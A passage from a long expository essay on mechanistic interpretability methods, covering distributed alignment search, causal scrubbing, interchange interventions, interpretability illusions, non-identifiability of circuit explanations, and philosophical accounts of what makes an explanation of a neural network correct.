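DAS did best on most variables, sometimes by a wide margin, and autoencoder features were no better than raw dimensions. The comparison favours DAS, which builds its directions to fit the hypothesis, while the masks can only select from existing features or dimensions. It also covers only variables that researchers had already thought of, so sparse autoencoders might still be useful for suggesting new ones.

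Swapping the whole vector did badly on average, but it scored 100 per cent in Llama's best layer when the target was the answer to a multiple-choice question. This corresponds to getting 18 in the addition example. By a late enough layer, the vector contains the source's answer, so the swap transfers that answer regardless of which algorithm produced it.

No method found convincing evidence of a carry. Gemma's scores were at chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Perhaps neither model carries a one, or perhaps they represent the carry in a form that linear directions can't isolate or at a position the experiment didn't include. A low score is evidence that the algorithm or an assumption about the carry's form or position is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

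*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports newer results on the same benchmark for two versions of DAS with added nonlinear functions, both from one team. On a city's country in Llama, both versions scored 70 per cent on average, against 58 for ordinary DAS in the same comparison. The team tried only one version on the carry, where it did no better than ordinary DAS (53 against 54). The organisers warn that the added flexibility might let such methods find variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for further checks.

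*From Directions to Regions* (2026) gets better results without supervision, using features based on the local geometry of activations. With a mask to select among them, these features beat sparse autoencoders and principal components by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL, and beat raw dimensions in five of six cases. So the poor results of sparse autoencoders don't extend to every method that learns features before anyone proposes an algorithm. Researchers have also continued to use DAS to study arithmetic. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

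### Replacing everything the hypothesis allows

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses a different test. It treats a hypothesis as a list of activation replacements that should not affect the network's performance, makes as many of them as possible at once, and measures how much of that performance remains.

Suppose the hypothesis is that A holds $x + y$, another activation, B, holds $z$, and the network adds the two. For the input (1, 2, 3), the experimenter can replace A with its state on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (2, 1, 8), and B with its state on any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 5, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. If A instead holds $y + z$ and B holds $x$, the network gets 9 from the first replacement and 7 from the second, and outputs 16.

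The full procedure works backwards from the output and repeats this at every step. For example, when computing the replacement for A, it also randomises the $z$ that goes into A, because the hypothesis implies that A does not depend on it. In effect, every path from the input to the output gets its own copy of the input. The experimenter then compares the average score of the scrubbed network with that of the original.

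Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to one hypothesis, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. Tracing the three heads could not have tested this hypothesis, because it describes a whole algorithm.

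Unlike causal tracing, causal scrubbing randomises everything that should not matter under the hypothesis, so performance can drop if the hypothesis leaves out a connection. It also replaces activations with ones from other inputs instead of adding noise. Redwood Research point out that noise may have no effect where activations are much larger than the noise.

### Explanations that pass one test and fail another

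Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both test an algorithm against a network. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compared the two methods in an Alignment Forum post and found that each accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

Scrubbing can accept an uninformative explanation. Suppose someone claims that A and B each hold all three numbers. Scrubbing can then replace A only with its state on an identical input, so the scrubbed network behaves exactly like the original and the claim gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention would test the claim, because it changes A and requires a prediction of the result. Scrubbing also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas IIA checks every pair of inputs separately.

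In other cases scrubbing is stricter than ordinary swaps. Suppose B affects the answer both directly and through a later component C, which also reads the input. Scrubbing can use one input for B's direct effect, another for its effect on C, and a third for what C reads from the input. Ordinary swaps can't produce that mixture, so an explanation might pass all of them and still fail scrubbing. I don't think this always counts against the explanation, because such a mixture may never occur in normal use.

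Some wrong explanations pass both tests. For example, an explanation of the adder could include an extra step that computes $x - z$ and then discards it. This explanation would still pass, because both tests measure only the output. It would fail the requirements of full causal abstraction if nothing in the network corresponded to the extra step. So an IIA of 100 per cent doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

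Early versions of the interchange method swapped only one variable at a time, which can also miss errors in an explanation. Jenner and colleagues describe a network in which five components do the same job and the output follows the majority. No single swap can change the output, so an explanation that gives the five components different jobs passes every single-swap test. Swapping several components at once shows that the explanation is wrong.

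A stricter test isn't necessarily better. Jenner argues that added strictness makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and that nobody knows how much it helps them hold for new kinds of input.

### From a trace to a test

Geiger and colleagues show that causal tracing fits into their framework, and they describe it in two ways. As mediation analysis, it corresponds to a chain of three variables:

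$$\text{input} \rightarrow \text{hidden state} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

If the indirect effect through the hidden state equals the total effect, the chain is a correct abstraction and needs no separate arrow from the input to the answer. The final vector at the last position passes this test, but the early site in GPT-2 XL doesn't, because it recovers only part of the total effect.

Their other description treats the added noise as an ablation. The three variables are then the input, the answer, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has damaged the network:

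$$\text{input} \rightarrow \text{answer} \leftarrow \text{damage}$$

This model has no variable for the concept under study. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a network uses a concept, but don't describe how it does so.

So causal tracing is a special case of causal abstraction, but it is a much weaker test than an interchange test. The hidden state in the chain is just the network's own vector, with no meaning attached, so the same chain would describe the adder whether it computed $x + y$ or $y + z$ first.

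Steering or editing the model can't supply the missing meaning. Geiger and colleagues note that steering can work through a vector that has the same value for every input. An interchange intervention on that vector would never change anything, so the network can't be using it to distinguish inputs.

To test an algorithm with causal tracing, the experimenter has to replace the noise with a second ordinary prompt, state what the restored state represents, and choose prompts for which rival hypotheses imply different answers. Some prompts should have answers that the swap is not expected to change. The experimenter then measures how often the model gives the predicted answer instead of how much of the original answer's probability returns.

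RAVEL already does much of this for factual recall. Its algorithm has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language, and another for which attribute the prompt asks about. A final step selects that attribute's value. If a state held Tokyo's whole identity, swapping it in for the Paris state would change the answers about both country and continent. If it held only the country, the answer about the continent would stay the same. A trace that uses only the question about the country can't distinguish these two cases.

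RAVEL leaves out how the model gets from the name to the attributes, the step that Meng and colleagues attributed to the middle-layer MLPs. A test of their account would need one variable for the identity of the Space Needle and another for its city. Swapping the identity before those MLPs should change the model's answers about the building's height, architect and location, while swapping the city after them should change only the answer about location.

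## Can interventions single out one explanation?

If an experimenter ran the swaps proposed for the Space Needle and every prediction came true, the results would rule out many explanations. However, an explanation other than the one tested might make the same predictions.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine its value. Often the evidence only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set whose members it can't distinguish. In the adding network, "A holds $x + y$" and "A holds $z$" were in the same class until the experimenter tried a second source.

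### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which form the rungs of a ladder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Kind of question | Example | What a positive answer doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Can a probe predict from an activation whether the model will refuse? | That the model computes its refusal there |
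| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | That this is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a refusal) |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with a particular harmful prompt. Which change to the activation would have made it refuse? | That the same change would work on other prompts |

Each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for every interpretability claim, the exact quantity it is about, the interventions that define this quantity, and the rival explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out. In a causal trace, the quantity is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" when the experimenter restores one state, and the interventions are adding noise and restoring that state. The rival explanations include that the state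 holds the city and that it holds only the identity of the building.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. For example, some papers described a patching result as showing that a component "encodes" something, or as identifying "the" circuit. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which many researchers may not mean as a counterfactual claim.

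Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific activation, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with only that activation changed. It is harder to test what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, because the experimenter must first decide which change to the activations counts as recognising harm, and several candidates may pass the same tests.

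### A direction that works but that the model doesn't use

Makelov and colleagues show how a successful patch can identify the wrong location. Suppose the activation inside an MLP consists of two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$, and the model has to distinguish prompts of type P from prompts of type Q. The first number is 1 for P and −1 for Q, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number is 0 for every ordinary prompt, but raising it to 1 would switch the model's answer from Q to P. The model gets its information about the type through a route that bypasses this MLP.

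The activation is therefore (1, 0) for P and (−1, 0) for Q. An experimenter can patch from P into Q in several ways:

| What the experimenter patches | Patched activation | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first number | (1, 0) | Q |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | Q |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | Q |
| The diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | P |

The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (1, 1), and adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch turns a difference in the first number, which has no effect, into a change in the second, which is normally constant. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The diagonal passes an interchange test even though the MLP contributes nothing to the model's choice between P and Q.

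Real MLPs can hold a lot of disconnected information. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 entries, which a matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads a signal about which position to avoid. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the position signal inside the MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the disconnected part of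 each direction. In the MLP, this is the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and in the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
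| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP had learned. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 XL's factual recall, where patching a direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this stopped working once they removed the direction's disconnected part.

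### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, object to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

They regard the IOI result as a null result, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right. They also warn that the logit score can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent and the wrong name gains what it loses, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the score because several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the model halfway to a different answer matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The average logit difference in their experiment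 was about 3.5, so a reduction of 46.7 per cent probably reflects a substantial shift.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other answer, and Wu and colleagues expect that many directions could do this. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The IOI experiment already met this standard, since its test sentences had new names and templates.

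Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look like an illusion. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third number carries the input to the output, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives 5. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives only 1.8.

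That calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the rescaled vector gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes the check. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. We therefore can't use the toy network to test whether the check works.

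Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. In the two-number example, the diagonals $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both distinguish P from Q, and they push the answer in opposite directions by the same amount. One could therefore say that the MLP carries the information twice and that the two effects cancel. This describes the same vectors in different coordinates, so no experiment on the MLP can refute it. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible because the effects would have to cancel exactly in MLP after MLP, even in one with random weights. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler description, but it doesn't come from an intervention.

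The two groups agree about where GPT-2 small carries the position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70 per cent of answers by intervening in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent by intervening in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking more than a direction's effect on the answer.

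### Joining two things the model keeps apart

A direction can mislead even when no part of it is dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues tested an absurd rule on Pythia-1B: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The model represents both gender and number but doesn't follow this rule. Using a map slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS, they combined the direction that separates the genders with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping this combined variable between sentences changed the verb to match the rule.

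Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but the same method also seemed to find the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary DAS had found little. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions involved, and the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also use the direction that separates carries from non-carries to change the answer by amounts other than 10. The deletion result isn't conclusive alone, because later components may have compensated. But together the results suggest that the swaps worked through a connection that the map had created.

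### Counting the explanations that pass

In a very small network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as computing whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or computing "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" separately and combining the results.

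They first searched for circuits and found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron's activation might be low when neither input is 1, medium when one is, and high when both are. The neuron can be read as an OR gate if the threshold for counting its output as 1 lies between low and medium, and as an AND gate if it lies between medium and high. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

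They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

The count of 159 mappings is more relevant here because those mappings had already passed every swap. The 45,543 interpretations only had to fit the neurons' activations on ordinary inputs, and swaps might have eliminated many of them.

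Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

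The researchers accept that language models might differ from these tiny networks, but reply that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

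### Matching any algorithm to any network

All 159 mappings assigned variables to groups of neurons. DAS also allows rotations, and a researcher could go further and allow any reversible function, which would make it possible to find variables that a network represents in a nonlinear way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

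- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose it computes $y + z$ first, but a researcher wants to show that it computes $S = x + y$. Since every input has its own activation, the function can work as a lookup table that assigns $S = 3$ to the activation for (1, 2, 3), whatever the network was computing. After the researcher changes $S$ to 9, the function has to turn the new combination back into an activation. Some activation makes the network output 12, so the function can return that one, and the swap succeeds because the function itself has carried out the algorithm's computation.

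The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible reversible networks as maps for the IOI task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on models with random weights, even though these models don't meet the assumption that the network solves the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance.

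The flexible maps did fail one check, with low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were not in their training data. Held-out sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this failure, because the maps worked on those.

One obvious response is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that models store information linearly, and a method limited to linear maps can't test that assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have them. Sutter and colleagues compare the choice of maps to an older, unresolved dispute about how powerful a probe should be, and recommend deciding case by case. *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also be too flexible, and proves that even rotations can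 produce the same error under stricter conditions.

A causal trace has no map, so it avoids this problem, but only because it makes no claim about what the vectors represent.

### Does a network have one true explanation?

How much these results matter depends partly on whether there is a single right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has one underlying explanation, which interpretability research should recover. If they are right, a test that many incompatible explanations pass is too weak to identify it.

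*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has a unique natural decomposition. Researchers often write about finding a network's "ground truth" features without having shown that such a decomposition exists. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and the result of ion channels opening and closing in another, and neither level is uniquely correct. Similarly, sparse autoencoders may split a network's activations into fewer or more features depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and they expect the best choice to vary with the purpose.

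Since researchers can inspect every operation in a network, rival explanations are different summaries of a known computation. Two explanations can both be right if they predict the same result for every intervention.

Several kinds of non-uniqueness are harmless. A reversible change of coordinates preserves an explanation, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes formally, so researchers can use whichever coordinates they prefer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed pair of detailed and simplified models can have more than one valid mapping between them. A coarse explanation can also be compatible with a finer one. And if a network contains two circuits that can each perform the same task, descriptions of both can be correct, as long as neither circuit is presented as the only one.

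Other cases are a problem for an explanation whatever its purpose. The claims that A holds $x + y$ and that A holds $y + z$ predict different answers for the same swap, so a pluralist has no more reason than anyone else to accept both. If Llama used the supposed carried one, deleting it should have harmed addition, unless something else compensated. When an algorithm matches a network with random weights, the match doesn't help anyone predict or control the network, so it fails the pluralist's own standard.

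The cancelling directions in the MLP are an intermediate case. The claim that the MLP carries the position signal twice, with opposite effects, is odd but consistent with the experiments. Reporting only one direction is misleading because readers would expect patching the whole MLP to change the answer, and it doesn't.

Some researchers would avoid the issue by judging interpretability methods only by their success on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail in real use. For example, an edit might pass the test but stop working when someone rephrases the question.

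They also suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. To steer a model, it may be enough to find the right group of directions, even if several related concepts share them. Editing knowledge requires separating the individual elements. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris without changing its height, a researcher needs to know whether the state over "le" holds the city or the building's whole identity. Either explanation is enough to predict whether restoring that state will bring "Seattle" back.

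## What must a theory of interpretability do, and does causal tracing do it?

Causal tracing can't tell whether the state over "le" holds the city or the building's identity. Whether that is a failure depends on which of three things causal tracing is meant to be:

- a method, which is a way of getting evidence about a network;
- a theory of how networks work, which is an account of what parts they have, how the parts combine, and what follows for cases nobody has tested;
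- a theory of interpretation, which is an account of what makes an explanation of a network correct.

"Theory of interpretability" can mean a theory of how a model works or a theory of what it takes to explain a model's behaviour. Medicine has counterparts to both theories and to the method of causal tracing: the theory of how a drug acts on the body, the philosophical question of what it takes to explain a recovery, and the clinical trial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Trials aren't faulted for this, because a trial is a method rather than a theory.

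Researchers usually describe patching as a method too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how models read code, follows Heimersheim and Nanda in treating a patching result as evidence that an activation contributes to a behaviour in a particular setup, not as a complete explanation of the algorithm. Asiaee classes causal tracing with methods that support a claim about some component of the network, rather than methods that test a separate high-level model. But a method can have a theory built into it, so these descriptions don't settle whether causal tracing is a theory. Philosophers of science have proposed standards for explanations that can help answer that question.

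### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation is the closest to what causal tracers do. According to Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. One example is the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\epsilon_0 r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\epsilon_0$ is a constant. The formula implies that doubling the distance halves the field. It follows from Coulomb's law, which also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The colour of the wire is irrelevant because changing it would not change the field.

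On this account, C causes E if E would change under some intervention on C that can affect E only through C. An explanation also needs a rule that connects values of C to values of E, though the rule may hold only over a limited range. For example, under Hooke's law, the force of a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, but this is true only until the spring deforms or breaks.

Causal tracing easily meets the standard for identifying a cause. Overwriting the hidden state at the token "le" changes the probability of "Seattle", and the experimenter changes nothing else directly. The state therefore affects the answer, at least when the rest of the subject is noisy.

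A trace doesn't provide a rule, however. It compares the clean state with a noisy one, which is like measuring a spring at only two lengths. Suppose a spring exerts no force at rest and 2 newtons when stretched by 0.1 metres. Both $F = 20X$ and $F = 200X^2$ fit these measurements, but at 0.05 metres the first gives 1 newton and the second gives 0.5. Ten samples of noise don't solve the problem, because they all damage the same name. To learn how the answer depends on the building, an experimenter would have to put in the state for the Colosseum, or for another building in Seattle.

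A trace also doesn't show which prompts its result applies to. The peak moves to other layers when someone rewords the prompt, and it disappears when the model is guessing. These exceptions limit the original finding without refuting it, but Saynova and colleagues had to sort the prompts by other means to find where the pattern stopped.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's standard can't explain why a high-level explanation is ever better than a low-level one, since the more detailed explanation always answers more what-if questions. Woodward has since responded to this objection. In a network, changing each number in a vector separately would answer more questions than replacing the whole vector, but a list of all the answers would hardly be a better explanation. Meng and colleagues reasonably chose to restore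 whole hidden states and windows of ten MLPs, but neither the traces nor Woodward's account can show that these are the units in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

### Parts and what they do

Another group of philosophers, the mechanists, ask for more than a reliable connection between cause and effect. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's 2005 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, similarly requires parts, operations and organisation. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the second cell. The cells and molecules are entities, and releasing, diffusing, binding and changing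 the voltage are activities. A diagram that shows only A → B → C is an incomplete explanation until someone can say what the arrows stand for.

Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a mechanism sketch. Their example is the discovery of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram showing the source of energy, the activation of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and the place in the cell where they join, but no step that put them in the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram included such a step, in which amino acids fit into differently shaped holes in RNA, but this turned out to be wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biologists found that this RNA was much the same in species with very different DNA, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins.

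A causal trace resembles Zamecnik's diagram. It gives two locations and some of their organisation, since the early site comes before the late one. But "restoring this state raises the probability of 'Seattle'" describes what the experimenter does to the network, not what any layer does. The trace leaves out the most important step, in which the name of a building leads to the name of a city.

The hypothesis that Meng and colleagues built on their traces is more like Watson's diagram, because it fills the gap with activities. On this hypothesis, MLPs recall properties of the subject, their outputs add up, and attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. These activities were not part of the trace. When Geva and colleagues found that attention selects an attribute instead of just copying, the account of the mechanism had to change, though none of the numbers in the original map had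 to.

Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close, but not the molecular process that opens them. Craver calls the model a sketch for that reason, but other philosophers argue that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Machamer and colleagues accept that each field stops at parts it considers unproblematic, so an explanation of factual recall doesn't have to cover every multiplication. But it does have to explain what a middle-layer MLP does, because researchers disagree about that.

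Traces also leave out the weights and the training that produced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wesley Salmon distinguished between explaining something by its causal history and explaining it by its internal mechanism. A trace concerns single runs of a finished model, so it can't explain why training led the model to recall facts in its middle layers. An explanation of the mechanism doesn't need this history, just as one can explain how a heart pumps without describing its evolution. But predicting where an untested model recalls facts probably would require it. For example, a mechanism for GPT-2 XL gives little guidance about the differences that Choe and colleagues found between Qwen and Llama models.

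### A definition written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt ideas like these to neural networks. They require a mechanistic explanation to have four properties:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network's own output probabilities. An explanation of why a chatbot called a search tool may also have to cover the software around the network.
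- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real things. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes from cause to effect step by step. "All metals expand when heated" gives no steps. "Heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the spacing between them" does.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

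The result of a trace and the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues do differently on these requirements:

| Requirement | The trace | The hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-level | Yes | Yes |
| Ontic | Yes, because the network really computes these states | Partly, because it is unclear whether MLPs contain separate stored facts |
| Causal-mechanistic | In part, because it finds a cause but not the steps | Yes, in outline |
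| Falsifiable | Only if someone uses it to predict new results | Yes |

The last row matters most for the claim that causal tracing is more than a measurement. The hypothesis implies that the middle-layer peak should be missing when the model has nothing to recall, and Saynova and colleagues found that it is missing when the model guesses. The hypothesis also includes the claims that attention in the late layers only copies information and that the order of the middle layers hardly matters, but later experiments count against both. So causal tracing led researchers to a testable hypothesis, part of which has failed.

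The four requirements say little about what a state represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a vector, from its content, such as the city of Seattle. They point out that researchers use the word "feature" for both. A trace can locate a vehicle, but finding the content takes further evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether activations represent a property:

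- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- Use: removing the information makes the model worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: an intervention can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

Causal tracing provides evidence that the model uses the information in a state, but doesn't show which information it uses, because noise on the name damages information about the city, the height and the architect together. It provides no evidence of misrepresentation, because restoring a clean state can only move the model back towards the right answer. A test of misrepresentation would have to make the model treat the Space Needle as a building in Rome. Even if swapping the vector for another did this, it would not explain why the original vector represents Seattle and not, say, the American north-west. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers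 have long argued about what gives a representation its content, and that the same question arises for networks.

### Good explanations and merely valid ones

An explanation can have all four properties and still be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is a complete list of the calculations a network performs on an input. The list is about the model, refers to real quantities, has no gaps and makes exact predictions, but it is as complicated as the network.

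Valid explanations can also conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two earlier studies that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for how the same model performs an algebraic task. To help researchers choose between explanations, the paper lists virtues that philosophers believe make an explanation more likely to be true. One is precision. "Objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "objects fall" because it rules out more possibilities. Another is simplicity. A simple explanation has fewer parts, as when astronomers replaced Ptolemy's many epicycles with orbits around the sun. A third is fruitfulness, which means predicting data that nobody used to devise the explanation.

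They define some of the virtues mathematically. Co-explanation, for example, measures how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for several observations together than separately. For two observations, in bits, it is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two facts a 50 per cent chance of a peak at the last subject token. If the peaks are independent under the explanation, the chance of both is 25 per cent and the co-explanation is $\log_2(0.25/0.25) = 0$. If the explanation is that one mechanism produces both peaks, so that either both appear or neither does, the chance of both is 50 per cent and the co-explanation is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit.

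Unification is the average of this quantity over the data that could occur if the explanation were true, so it doesn't depend on actual observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations poorly on co-explanation, unification and connection to general laws, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. The hypothesis about factual recall does somewhat better on the first two, because it proposes one mechanism for thousands of facts and the early site has appeared in many models. It does no better on general laws, since it includes no principle for predicting which layers will be decisive in a new model.

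It is also only modestly precise. In a network with 48 layers, "middle layers" could refer to many of them, and the traces of individual facts often peak outside that range.

The hypothesis does worst on a virtue that comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance

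$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

Replacing "attention copies" with "attention selects" made the account of factual recall fit the data better and added almost no complexity, so the 2022 version was easy to vary by this definition. That is understandable for a new hypothesis, but it also reflects how little the traces constrained the claim about attention.

### Assumptions and theories

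The best argument against calling causal tracing a theory is that people who disagree about how the network works can use it equally well. Two researchers could run the same traces and agree on every number, but still disagree about whether the middle-layer MLPs recall the city or only prepare the name for later layers, which is a question a theory of factual recall would have to answer.

Kadu and colleagues give a formal version of this point. They define a hypothesis as a function that predicts the output from the states of the chosen components. The states that an experiment reaches determine which hypotheses it can tell apart, even before anyone looks at the outputs. But functions that agree on a finite number of states can differ arbitrarily elsewhere, so the researcher first has to choose which class of functions to consider, and patching doesn't determine that choice. These hypotheses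 are also coarser than algorithms, because two algorithms that make the same predictions from the components' states count as the same hypothesis.

On the other side, no experiment is free of theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this argument about sparse autoencoders, whose users may think they are letting the data speak for itself but have already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind claims from activation patching:

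- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway.
- The score reflects the property that the researcher cares about.

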